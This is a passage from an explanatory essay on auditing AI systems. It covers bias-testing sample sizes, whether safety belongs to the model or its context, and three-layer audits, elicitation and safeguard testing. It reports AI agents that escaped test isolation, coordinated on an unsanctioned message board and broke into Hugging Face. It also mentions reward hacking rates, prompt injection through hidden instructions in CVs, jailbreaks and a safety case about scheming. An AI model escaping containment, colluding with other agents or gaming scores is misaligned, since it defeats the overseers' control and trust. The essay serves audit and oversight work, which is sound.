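The gap is small, and the formula divides by its square, so n is large. The same formula gives only 248 trials per group for a gap between rates of 15% and 25%.

The 8,070 trials per group cover one task, in one language, with one wording of the instructions. If the auditor tests ten tasks in ten languages with ten wordings, the 1,000 combinations require 2 × 8,070 × 1,000, or about 16 million, trials across both groups.

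The auditor can use a smaller sample by sending each CV twice, changing only the name, and counting how often the decision flips. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) reports flips in 5% to 20% of such pairs. However, 1,000 tests at the 5% level would produce about 50 false findings even if the model treated everyone alike. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 1,000, which raises z₁ to about 4.06.

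| Design, for a gap of 2 points and 80% power | Trials per combination | Trials for 1,000 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 16,140 | 16 million |
| Pairs, 20% of decisions flip | 7,840 | 8 million |
| Pairs, 5% of decisions flip | 1,960 | 2 million |
| Separate groups, corrected for 1,000 tests | 49,300 | 49 million |
| Pairs, 20% flip, corrected for 1,000 tests | 24,000 | 24 million |

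A big developer could afford to run this many trials, since 16 million would cost $160,000 at an assumed cent each. Having people read the outputs would cost much more, because at two minutes each, 16 million outputs would take one reader about 300 working years.

An auditor could also measure just the average gap across all 1,000 combinations, which would take only about 16,000 trials, or 16 per combination. But biases in opposite directions could then cancel out, as they can in pooled hiring data.

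The more serious problem is that the figure of 1,000 is arbitrary. Multiplying by ten scaffolds would make it 10,000, and multiplying again by ten kinds of user would make it 100,000. Nobody can show that the list is complete, however many combinations the auditor tests.

### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Some of these difficulties also affect facial recognition. The formula B = f(M, S, C) fits it, with the matching algorithm as M, the threshold, cameras and watchlist as S, and the street and the officers as C. The gap between the laboratory's results and those from Chelmsford suggests that S and C matter there too. Facial recognition and general-purpose models therefore differ only in how much they depend on context, and the formula alone can't show that general-purpose models need a different kind of audit.

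Relins and Birks overstate the contrast. They write that findings about a narrow system in one setting "said something meaningful" about the same task elsewhere, because the task stayed the same. The task stayed the same in Essex too, but the laboratory's figure was still a poor guide.

The pass mark is also partly a matter of degree. Others could dispute the chosen limit on false alerts, but the police had a body with enough authority over that one use to set it.

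The missing purpose and population are a different kind of problem from missing test conditions. After the Essex results, anyone could list what the laboratory's test had left out, such as winter light and the force's own cameras, and each further test under those conditions would bring the evidence closer to the real use. A general-purpose model has no particular use to test against, so an auditor can add languages and tasks for years without being able to say how much is left to test.

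Errors in a language model's yes-or-no decisions are as easy to count as errors in face matching, but errors in an essay are harder to count. Even a yes-or-no decision may have no known right answer, since nobody knows for certain which applicants deserved an interview. An auditor can avoid this problem by sending the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and checking whether the two decisions agree. This test detects unequal treatment, but it would not detect a model that turned down good candidates of both sexes equally often.

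### Testing a smaller claim

The differences in kind arise when an auditor makes a claim about the model in general. If the claim is narrower, most of the procedure's preconditions are met again.

Arcuschin and colleagues gave seven models three fixed jobs: choosing whom to interview, approving loans and admitting students. Another language model read a few dozen sample applications and suggested attributes that might sway the decisions. The researchers then made two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and compared the decisions. Using 766 to 2,500 pairs per attribute, they found 52 cases in which an attribute shifted a model's decisions, by 3.4 percentage points on average, even though the model's written reasoning rarely gave it as a reason. Some of the attributes, such as fluency in Spanish or a formal tone, had not come up in earlier hand-designed studies, so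 the auditor doesn't have to think of every bias in advance.

With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and a correction for multiple tests, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 4 to 5 points, so it would usually miss the 2-point gap in the illustration above. The loan and admissions applications were synthetic. The researchers used their own prompts, so a vendor's tool with other instructions might behave differently. They leave open whether any given shift is unfair, since that depends on the context. The method restores a purpose, a set of inputs and a countable error, but a law or whoever commissions the audit still has to set the pass mark.

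This is evidence against the strongest conclusions of Relins and Birks. They want governance rules to treat any system built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, "however narrow its packaged task appears". That is a sensible warning, because the model can still fail in ways that a single-purpose system can't. But it doesn't follow that nobody can measure the system's accuracy or bias at its one task. Their own recommendation supports this, since they want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have methods and findings for specific policing tasks, which they call "a concrete and achievable standard".

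An auditor who narrows the claim has to say so in the report. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose replacing "model M is aligned" with a statement that model M, with scaffold S in context C, scores X on named measures. They accept "not measured" as an honest entry for the rest. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) similarly asks evaluators to name the uses and populations that a test represents poorly, and to explain how that limits the results. In the hiring case, an auditor might find that this model version, with the vendor's instructions of a given date, treated paired CVs for warehouse jobs alike to within three points. The employer could use that finding, but it would not cover sales jobs.

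Narrow claims are harder to compare, because buyers have no common scale for choosing between models if every application needs its own test. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this objection and suggest running every model inside the same few standard scaffolds. The results would be comparable, but they would describe the standard scaffolds, not the vendor's. Narrow claims also shift work to companies that build and use applications, which are often smaller than the model provider and know less about the model. Many of them already collect data on clicks, returning customers and completed tasks, but those figures don't show whether a user could have spotted a wrong answer.

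Other claims are no longer useful once an auditor narrows them. Suppose a government asks whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Showing that the model refuses inside one vendor's customer-service tool doesn't settle this, because a malicious user will choose a different scaffold. The auditor has to find out whether any scaffold would bring out the ability. A single success shows that one does, but no number of failures can rule it out, so an auditor who finds nothing can report only which scaffolds they tried and how much effort they put in.

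## Choosing the target

A government worried about biological weapons and an employer worried about its hiring need to test different things. Researchers disagree about how often the model itself is the right target, and the arguments on both sides help an auditor choose between the model, the application and the organisation.

### The case for looking beyond the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on tests of the model. They argue that, with a few exceptions, a question about safety is meaningful only if it specifies a context.

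Their best-known example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into clicking a link or opening an attachment. In their own small tests, language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person from public information. But the text of a phishing email can be ordinary. It might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The malicious part is the file, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse legitimate emails too, including honest marketing.

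The facts that separate a harmful request from a legitimate one often aren't in the request, and an attacker decides how many of them the model sees. Better training can't supply facts the model never receives, so a model that has to guess will help some attackers and refuse some honest users.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this to bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about general biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of never helping. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still help a propagandist, who would ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately. They cite research that found true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

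*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) addresses the same problem and proposes that the provider get the missing context by checking users' credentials, such as the institution they work for. Classifiers would sort the model's outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and only users with the right credentials would receive outputs in a restricted category. The proposal is conceptual, but it shows why an auditor might test the model as a service instead of the model alone. The protection would depend on facts about users, so a copy of the weights running on someone else's machine would not have it.

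Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so they think it important to train models to refuse requests for it. They put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the subject consented. Many developers refuse to generate any intimate images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile trade-off. An auditor can test the model itself for such a blanket rule, even though the harm it prevents depends on context.

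The title is also broader than the essay's argument, which is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They leave out people's overreliance on flawed models for medical or legal advice, where they say studying models makes sense. An auditor who took the title literally would drop some tests that Narayanan and Kapoor support.

They also see a use for red teaming, which means attacking a model to test it. They think testers should look for early warning of new abilities, such as automating a whole cyberattack, rather than ask whether anyone could misuse the model, which is always possible. They want third parties to lead this work because developers have a reason not to look. A developer that finds dangerous text in its model's answers can train the model differently. One that finds its model can run an attack may have no fix,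 and if it released the model, it would do so knowing about that ability.

The phishing argument is also weaker for a model that can run a whole attack. A model that writes one email has almost no evidence of the crime, but an agent, meaning a model that carries out many steps with software tools, has far more if it also builds the fake web page and collects the passwords. Although an attacker can still split the work between separate sessions, an auditor can fairly expect more of an agent that handles the whole job than of a model that receives one request.

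The two researchers still rely mainly on defences outside the model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment, and they want society's resilience, which they call the most neglected part, to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection that doesn't depend on controlling the models. They also plan to test frequently how well agents handle long, messy tasks as models and scaffolds improve, which is close to the early warning they asked for in 2024. Their position therefore supports testing a model's ability, but not treating a good result as proof that the model is safe in use.

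### What belongs to the model

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe accepts that many safety measures belong in the system or the deployment context, but argues that some belong in the model and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly ask where anyone can judge whether something is safe, while O'Keefe asks where it makes sense to intervene, so both can be right about the same case. For example, a provider may stop some careless criminals by training its model to refuse obvious requests for phishing emails, but no test of the model will show how many phishing emails reach people's inboxes.

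Research on removing knowledge from models supports O'Keefe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that trained refusals and filters guard against dangerous outputs but leave the knowledge in the model, where a determined attacker may still reach it. Christ Church, Oxford, reports that researchers instead filtered unwanted knowledge out of the training data, and the resulting models did just as well on standard tasks such as common-sense reasoning. Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, a co-author, said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts.

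If a model still lacks an ability after someone has tried to train it in, the limitation is, for practical purposes, a property of the model. An application built on the model may still have the ability, because a search tool might fetch the missing documents. An auditor who finds that a model doesn't know something still has to check what the application lets it look up.

Safety engineers have long judged products in their context of use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety, and call AI developers' work on the general capabilities of their models "upstream" safety. Downstream analysis starts from a hazard, meaning a situation that could cause harm, and works back to the faults that could produce it. Hazards change with the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home might injure a frail person who moves unexpectedly, so engineers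 limit the force it can use. In a factory, maintenance staff are most likely to be at risk, and need a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

Car makers have a standard that lets them analyse a part without knowing which car it will go into. One of the three York researchers advised on an electric motor for which this was difficult, because covering every possible arrangement of motors was more complex than analysing one actual design. A car might have a motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle plus one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. The motor had only a handful of possible arrangements, whereas nobody can list all the uses of a language model.

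McDermid and colleagues also compare error rates. Safety engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations, while tests have found that attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeed tens of percent of the time. They point out that whether such a success rate is acceptable depends on the context of use, which developers' safety frameworks largely leave out.

Even so, they give a strong reason to examine the model as well, which is that products built on the same model can all fail in the same way at once. They imagine a fault that hits the booking systems of every form of transport at the same time. Each transport regulator sees only its own sector, so they suggest that national AI regulators take on risks that cross sectors. A shared weakness can also undermine a single product. If a vendor uses the same model to write answers and check them, the model may miss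 its own mistakes. Two different models trained on the same data may also have similar limitations.

McDermid and colleagues would like model tests to give application auditors a list of the general ways the model goes wrong. One is distributional shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions in use. The auditor of a self-driving car would turn this into specific questions, such as whether road signs in Germany have the same meanings and sizes as those in France. The researchers call this idea speculative. Engineers can easily say what a conventional system is deviating from, but this is much less clear for a general-purpose model.

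Some harm happens before any application exists. During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model used only inside the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

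The right target here was the model in its test environment, together with the organisation that ran the test. An application audit could not have prevented the incident, because there was no application. Testing the model alone might not have been enough either, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluations and the controls meant to isolate them failed.

### Auditing in three layers

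Mökander and colleagues propose auditing the developer, the model and the application rather than choosing one. They reject the objection that application audits are enough, calling it a false dichotomy. Auditors can find some risks only in the application, but the provider can manage others better at an earlier stage. A provider doesn't control everything that determines whether a product causes harm, but it is responsible for taking proportionate precautions against reasonably foreseeable risks at the stages it does control.

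This reply supports auditing the provider more than auditing the model, because it is the provider that takes precautions. The case for model audits rests more on efficiency. A limitation of the model can affect every application built on it, so auditors can use one finding to warn many vendors, most of whom would never have looked for the problem.

In the governance audit, the auditor reviews the provider's procedures and quality management, where in-house experts may overlook critical flaws because of confirmation bias. The auditor also compiles a dated record of the model's intended purpose, design choices, training data and tests, and maps who is responsible for what. Mökander and colleagues illustrate the value of this work with the companies that *Gender Shades* tested, whose systems improved quickly once the results were public. They infer that the systems' earlier flaws came more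 from poor risk management than from any limit of the technology. The quick improvement is consistent with that inference but doesn't prove it.

Governance auditors need the widest access of the three. Their full report goes to the provider's management and usually stays private, though they can share selected evidence from it with law enforcers and downstream developers. A vendor that buys access to the model may therefore see only the selected evidence.

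The Hugging Face incident shows why auditors should look at the organisation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached the platform until a week later. A test of the model can't show who watches an internal evaluation or how quickly a warning reaches them. Mökander and colleagues had already asked governance auditors to examine safeguards around high-risk projects that providers may prefer not to discuss publicly. What outsiders can learn also depends on the company's cooperation. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI dictated the terms of METR's investigation and confined it to one week of a two-month episode.

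In the model audit, the auditor looks for the model's abilities and limits without assuming a particular use. Mökander and colleagues recommend choosing characteristics that are relevant to real social risks, affect applications predictably, and can be measured with available tools. Their examples are performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and information security, by which they mean how hard it is to extract training data from the model.

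Truthfulness barely meets the condition that a model's audit results should predict how applications built on it will behave. A model with a strong score on a general test of truthfulness may still be unreliable in a specialised field. Information security meets the condition better, because data that a model has memorised can leak from any application that lets users query it freely.

In an application audit, the auditor checks that the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the provider intended, and that the product's effects on people are acceptable. If the purpose is unlawful, the model's performance is irrelevant. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits for all providers of large language models but use application audits more selectively.

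Each audit produces findings that the others can use. In the hiring case, the governance audit might record that the provider forbids customers to reject applicants without human review. The model audit might find that the model reads CVs in Polish less reliably than CVs in English. An auditor of the vendor's screening tool would then check whether recruiters review rejections and what the vendor does about Polish CVs. Once the tool is in use, the provider would receive records of its outputs and use them to improve the model and correct the model's documentation. The next governance audit would check that the provider has a procedure for doing this.

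The last of these transfers is the hardest to arrange because the vendor has little reason to send its records to a supplier. They contain applicants' personal data and perhaps evidence of the vendor's own faults. Mökander and colleagues suggest that providers make access to a model conditional on an application audit. A provider could enforce that condition on customers who use its API, but could do little to enforce it on a vendor that has downloaded published weights.

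They admit several limits. A test may not measure the concept it is named after, and people define concepts such as fairness in ways that no system can satisfy all at once. In 2023, when they wrote, there was no settled set of institutions to do the audits. They consider private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profit organisations and international bodies as possible auditors, and warn that private auditors depend on good relations with the companies they audit. The scheme also assumes that few organisations can train such models. If models were personalised for each user, auditors would have many versions of each to examine.

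Some harms also come from technology that works as intended. If a model translates well enough to put translators out of work, an auditor has no fault to report. Mökander and colleagues say this, but it contradicts their earlier claim that the activities in the scheme are jointly sufficient to identify the risks of language models.

### Three questions for choosing

Few employers or small regulators can pay for all three audits, so they need to know where to start. Everyone involved first has to agree on which components count as part of the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example where this was unclear. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind had argued in its safety case that its AI was unable to scheme, which roughly means to pursue hidden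 aims against its developer's wishes. The published case did not make clear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. Its stated scope was internal deployment, but it did not fully describe which teams would use the model or for what.

The boundary can also move during the work. *AI Safety* (2026) points out that the audited system may be a bare model or an agent with its own scaffold and guardrails, and that when someone adds a layer of supervision, the whole combination may become the next target. Once auditors fix the boundary, three questions help them decide where to start.

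**Does the harm depend on the context?** The auditor can check by imagining the same output reaching different people. Reciting a stranger's home address from training data is a breach of privacy in almost any application, but a recommended dose of a medicine may be right for one patient and dangerous for another. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations test isolated answers without accounting for who is asking, which is partly why scores often fail to predict how real systems perform. Where the harm depends on context, tests of the model can support claims about what the model can do, but claims about harm need evidence from an application.

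An auditor can test whether a property depends on the scaffold by changing the instructions, tools and filters and checking whether the finding persists. Knowledge usually does, while refusals may not. Testing is necessary because the same scaffold can affect two models very differently, as Vishwarupe and colleagues found. Memorised data, however, stays in the weights under every scaffold. Anyone who extracts a private address with one prompt has shown that the weights contain it, even if a filter hides it elsewhere. Memorised data is therefore an exception to the claim in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that safety properties cannot be assessed independently of the surrounding system.

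The right target depends partly on who can fix the problem. Only the provider can change the training data. The vendor of a hiring tool can reword its instructions to the model, remove names from CVs before the model sees them, or buy a different model. The employer can make recruiters read further down the list of candidates. Nobody can recall weights once a provider has published them, so tests of whether a model helps with weapons are most useful before release. If nobody has the job of noticing a problem, the organisation is the right target.

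The answer about context determines what the auditor can conclude, and the answer about persistence determines whether tests of the bare model are good enough evidence for it. Knowing who can change the property tells the auditor who has to take part and who needs the results. Applied to eight common worries, the questions give these starting points:

| Worry | Does the harm depend on context? | Does the property persist whatever the scaffold? | Who can change it? | Where to start |
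|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model recites private data from its training text | Very little | Yes, though a filter may hide it | Model provider | Model audit, then a governance audit of how the provider chose its data |
| The model could help an amateur make a weapon | Partly, but one malicious user is enough | The ability does, but refusals may not | Model provider, mainly before release | Model audit with thorough elicitation, then the service's safeguards |
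| The screening tool discriminates | Yes, on the vacancy, the recruiters and local law | Not reliably | Vendor and employer, and in part the provider | Application audit |
| A health chatbot gives wrong advice | Yes, on the patient and on whether a clinician checks | Gaps in knowledge often do, but failing to ask about allergies does not | Vendor and model provider | Application audit, guided by the model's known weaknesses |
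| Criminals use the model to write phishing emails | Almost entirely | Yes, but the ability is ordinary writing | Provider, by monitoring accounts, and email services, by scanning messages | Account monitoring and email defences |
| Agents escape from a test environment | Yes, on their tools and how well the developer isolates them | Unknown without tests | Developer | Governance audit, with tests of the model in that environment |
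| One fault affects many products at once | The severity does | Only a persistent fault would affect them all | Model provider, and regulators across sectors | Model audit, and a count of the products that rely on the model |
| The vendor would not notice if scores went wrong | The worry is about an organisation | Not applicable | Vendor's managers | Audit of the vendor's procedures, which the three layers leave out |

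The table gives a starting point for each worry, but some worries need a second audit. *AI Safety* also divides failures into model failures and system failures, but it does so by where each failure is mainly located and does not claim that each has a single cause.

Neither a model audit nor an application audit would show much about phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a provider can detect misuse more easily by reviewing an account's history than by judging requests one at a time, since one account may have sent hundreds. In 2024 they noted that developers had published too little to show how well such monitoring worked. An audit of the monitoring would fill that gap, but the provider would have to give the auditors access to its records.

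Some of the institutions needed to audit health chatbots already exist. Medical devices go through testing and certification before they reach the market, and Mökander and colleagues suggest adding the application audit to those procedures. A chatbot offered for general conversation may never go through them, even if many of its users ask about their symptoms.

In the hiring case, the employer should start with the vendor's tool. If the tool treats paired CVs differently, the vendor can send the same CVs to the model without the tool's instructions. If the gap remains, that suggests a problem in the model, which the vendor can report to the provider or avoid by switching models. If the gap disappears, the vendor should check its instructions first.

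## How to audit the model

A vendor that sends paired CVs straight to the model learns only how that model performs one task. The provider or a regulator will want to know more, and may commission an audit of the model itself. The auditor must then choose a version of the model, a claim, a set of properties and a way to test them, in roughly that order, because each decision limits what the later tests can establish.

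Mökander and colleagues name two groups who need the audit results. The provider uses them to retrain the model and to decide which uses its licence should forbid. Companies that build on the model use them to design around its weak points. The provider learns most from the individual prompts the model failed on, while these companies mainly need to know under what conditions it fails, so the auditor should record both.

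### Fixing the version and the settings

A product name does not identify a model, because the provider can change the model behind it. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, point out that people also continually retrain and re-upload open models, which anyone can download, making it hard to know which version to audit and when. For downloaded weights, the auditor can record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For a model behind an API, the auditor needs the provider's written assurance that the version will stay fixed during the tests.

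The test settings also belong in the record. *Measured or Real* (2026) tested small open models on the same 2,365 multiple-choice questions in 32 ways, varying the wording, the order of the options and the number of solved examples shown first. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, varied by 26 percentage points, while that of a model from the same family with three times as many weights varied by only 4. Most of the variation in Qwen2.5-0.5B came from the number of solved examples, but in another model of the same size it came mostly from the wording, so an auditor can't know in advance which setting matters. The leading models are far larger and may vary less, but an auditor can find out only by running the test in several ways.

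Many models can also spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, where most usage happens, and ability tests at the highest, to get an upper bound. Both choices are sensible, but the safety results don't show that the model is as safe at the highest setting.

The auditor then states which safeguards are on. A provider can switch off filters and account monitoring for an auditor, but removing trained refusals means testing a different version of the model, trained to refuse less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the hacking ability of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that lacked the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in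 five hours*. The result describes what someone who got past the guardrails could do with the model, which is more than an ordinary customer could do.

### Wording the claim

The auditor should write down the claim before running any tests, because its wording determines what evidence would support it. One clear success is enough to show that the model can do something, but a claim that it does something in 3% of cases requires a sample and a definition of what counts as a case.

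Whether a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest risk level for cybersecurity, can depend on how an auditor reads a single word. A model reaches the level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also reaches the level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Two auditors could easily disagree about "many" and "hardened", so each word needs a number or a list of examples.

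In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the safety report published with a model), OpenAI decided that the model had reached this level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The institute's test supports a narrower claim, that this version can break into one simulated company network with its guardrails off. The institute's staff spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and a typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. How far the result applies to real critical systems depends on how closely the simulation resembles them.

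Twelve successes in 12 attempts also show that the attack is dependable. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. The same arithmetic makes repeated failures less reassuring. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but if it also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. At that rate, an attacker with a few thousand dollars could afford enough attempts to succeed.

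### Choosing what to measure

Mökander and colleagues argue that the properties audited in a model should matter socially, carry over to applications and be measurable. Resistance to indirect prompt injection is one property that meets all three criteria. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, as a job applicant might in a CV. Vulnerability to it affects any application that reads documents from strangers, and an auditor can measure it by planting instructions and counting how often the model follows them.

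Models differ widely in how easily attacks compromise them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch article, describes a tracker in which the startup Gray Swan compares models on 17 indicators. Gray Swan put the probability of compromise across 15 attacks at 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A vendor choosing a model to read CVs could act on a difference that big, even though the vendor's own filters would change both figures.

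The tracker also covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task. Rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An auditor should measure reward hacking early, because a model that does it often may have inflated scores on other tests too.

Some properties meet the criteria only after the auditor has defined them more precisely. TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions across 38 fields, gives a single percentage for truthfulness. Mökander and colleagues suggest also measuring how bad the worst falsehoods are, since two models with the same percentage can differ greatly in the harm their errors would do. Other properties require special access. To measure how readily a model repeats rare passages from its training text, the auditor needs the text as well as the model. Training methods that reduce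 this memorisation usually lower accuracy and take longer, so a bad result is also hard to fix.

### Inspecting the model or sampling its uses

Auditors can examine some features of a model without choosing a specific use for it, mainly by checking the training data for gaps and inconsistencies. If very little of the data is in Polish, they have reason to expect trouble with Polish CVs. Inspecting data has an advantage over behavioural tests because a dataset, unlike a model, can't behave differently when someone examines it. But the datasets are enormous, and checking them is expensive and technically hard. A gap in the data is also only a likely cause of failure, so auditors still have to test whether the failure occurs. Governance auditors review how the provider collected its data, so the two teams should agree who checks what.

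The alternative is to test the model on a range of sample uses and combine the results. Mökander and colleagues think this more promising for measuring performance. It requires the auditor to decide how much each use counts, and that decision can reverse the result, as an invented example shows:

| Sample use | Model A | Model B | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising meetings | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
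| Scoring CVs | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| Answering questions about medicines | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.78 | 0.83 | |
| Average, weighted by share of requests | 0.885 | 0.845 | |

With equal weights, model B wins. Weighted by what people ask for, model A wins, because 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.885, while the same sum for B gives 0.845. For any weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, A's lead over B is

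0.10 × w₁ − 0.05 × w₂ − 0.20 × w₃

If the second and third uses have equal weights, A comes out ahead when the first use has more than about 56% of the total weight.

Neither set of weights is neutral. Equal weights make medicines a third of the average, though they account for only a tenth of requests. Weighting by requests counts a wrong dose no more heavily than a clumsy summary. If errors about medicines counted ten times as much as other errors, B would again score higher, by 0.82 to 0.75. The auditor should therefore publish the score for each use beside any average, so that the maker of a medicines chatbot can ignore the average and look at the 0.60 for medicines.

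### Looking for the ceiling

An average suits a buyer who is comparing models. It is no use to a government that wants to know whether a model could help with an attack, because an attacker will choose whichever scaffold works best. The quantity that matters is the highest score that any scaffold can bring out:

ability(M) = maximum over all S of score(M, S)

M is again the model's weights and S the scaffold. The government needs an upper bound on this quantity, a level that no scaffold will exceed. Testing gives only a lower bound, because an auditor can't try every scaffold and an untried one may produce a higher score. The UK institute stressed this about Zero Energy, saying that its results showed the models' minimum abilities and that their real abilities were probably greater.

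Elicitation narrows the gap between what a model does in tests and what it can do. The auditor gives the model more time to reason, better tools, repeated attempts, and prompts written by people who know the field. With enough access, the auditor can also train the model further on similar tasks. Such changes can raise a model's scores. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, a configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra made for lawyers scores higher than the standard model on the same legal assignments. An auditor who had tested only the standard model would have underestimated what GPT-6.2 Astra could do.

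Refusals need separate treatment because they don't show whether the model could have answered a dangerous question. Counting every refusal as a success gives a cautious upper estimate for that test, but it also makes a model that merely refuses more often than its predecessor appear more capable.

Auditors seldom test the dangerous task itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory procedure GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using three harmless organisms as stand-ins. A substitute like this adds a gap between the test task and the real one to the existing gap between the scaffolds tried and the best one possible. Auditors who recommend a limit on some ability should therefore set the warning threshold well below the level they consider dangerous.

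### Looking for the floor

A company that relies on a model cares about how badly it does at its worst. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, call this the reliability floor and set out to measure it for 18 models from leading providers. They wrote 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

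The researchers scored the same answers in two ways. The lenient score gives credit if the model succeeds at least once in several attempts, so it measures the best the model can do. The strict score gives credit only if the model succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and reached 100% on the lenient score for families, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict score (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

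Two models can each be right 97% of the time on a single try but differ in consistency. If one always fails on the same 3% of questions, it gets the other 97% right four times in a row. If the other fails at random, it gets only 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of questions right four times in a row. A vendor can find the first model's bad questions and route them to a person. The second model's errors could turn up anywhere, so the vendor would have to check every answer.

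The 85.8% comes from questions that were harder than a random sample of easy ones, so it does not estimate how reliable these models are on simple questions in general. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models, all from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, got it wrong in at least one of four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Visual perception errors matter less to an employer whose tool receives CVs as text than to one whose tool reads scanned pages. The test uses single questions without tools, so it provides little evidence about the reliability of agents.

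An incomplete search for a model's ceiling or floor makes the model look safer than it is. A scaffold the auditor didn't try could reveal more ability, and an untried variant could reveal less reliability.

### Testing the safeguards

After measuring what the model can do with its safeguards off, the auditor turns them on and tries to get past them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these two steps in separate parts. Separating them helps because a low score with safeguards on could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it refused to use it.

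Auditors who make a claim about safeguards should state how much effort a successful attack took, including the number of attempts, the hours and the attackers' expertise. Finding no successful attack is weak evidence that the safeguards work if two people tried for an afternoon.

Findings about safeguards can also go out of date sooner than findings about ability. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it adjusted when its GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests because the models had become easier to jailbreak, or talk out of refusing. Tests run before the adjustment measured safeguards that no longer exist. OpenAI also plans to offer a small group of approved customers a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. The same weights will then have at least two sets of safeguards, and the auditor needs a separate result for each.

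### Reporting to those who build on the model

The report should let a vendor find the entries relevant to its product. For the screening tool, useful entries might be that the model follows hidden instructions in one document in 40, reads Polish less reliably than English, and was not tested on scanned pages. Each entry should list the model version, the settings and the state of the safeguards. Mökander and colleagues suggest including information about the training data and interactive model cards, which are summaries that let a reader explore how a model performs. The vendor still has to check how far each entry holds in its own product.

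OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a wide range of subjects, including jailbreaks, health advice, invented facts, deception and tests by outside organisations. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI added a warning to its alignment section that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Readers of any model audit need that warning at publication, next to the results it qualifies.

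### Where model audits go wrong

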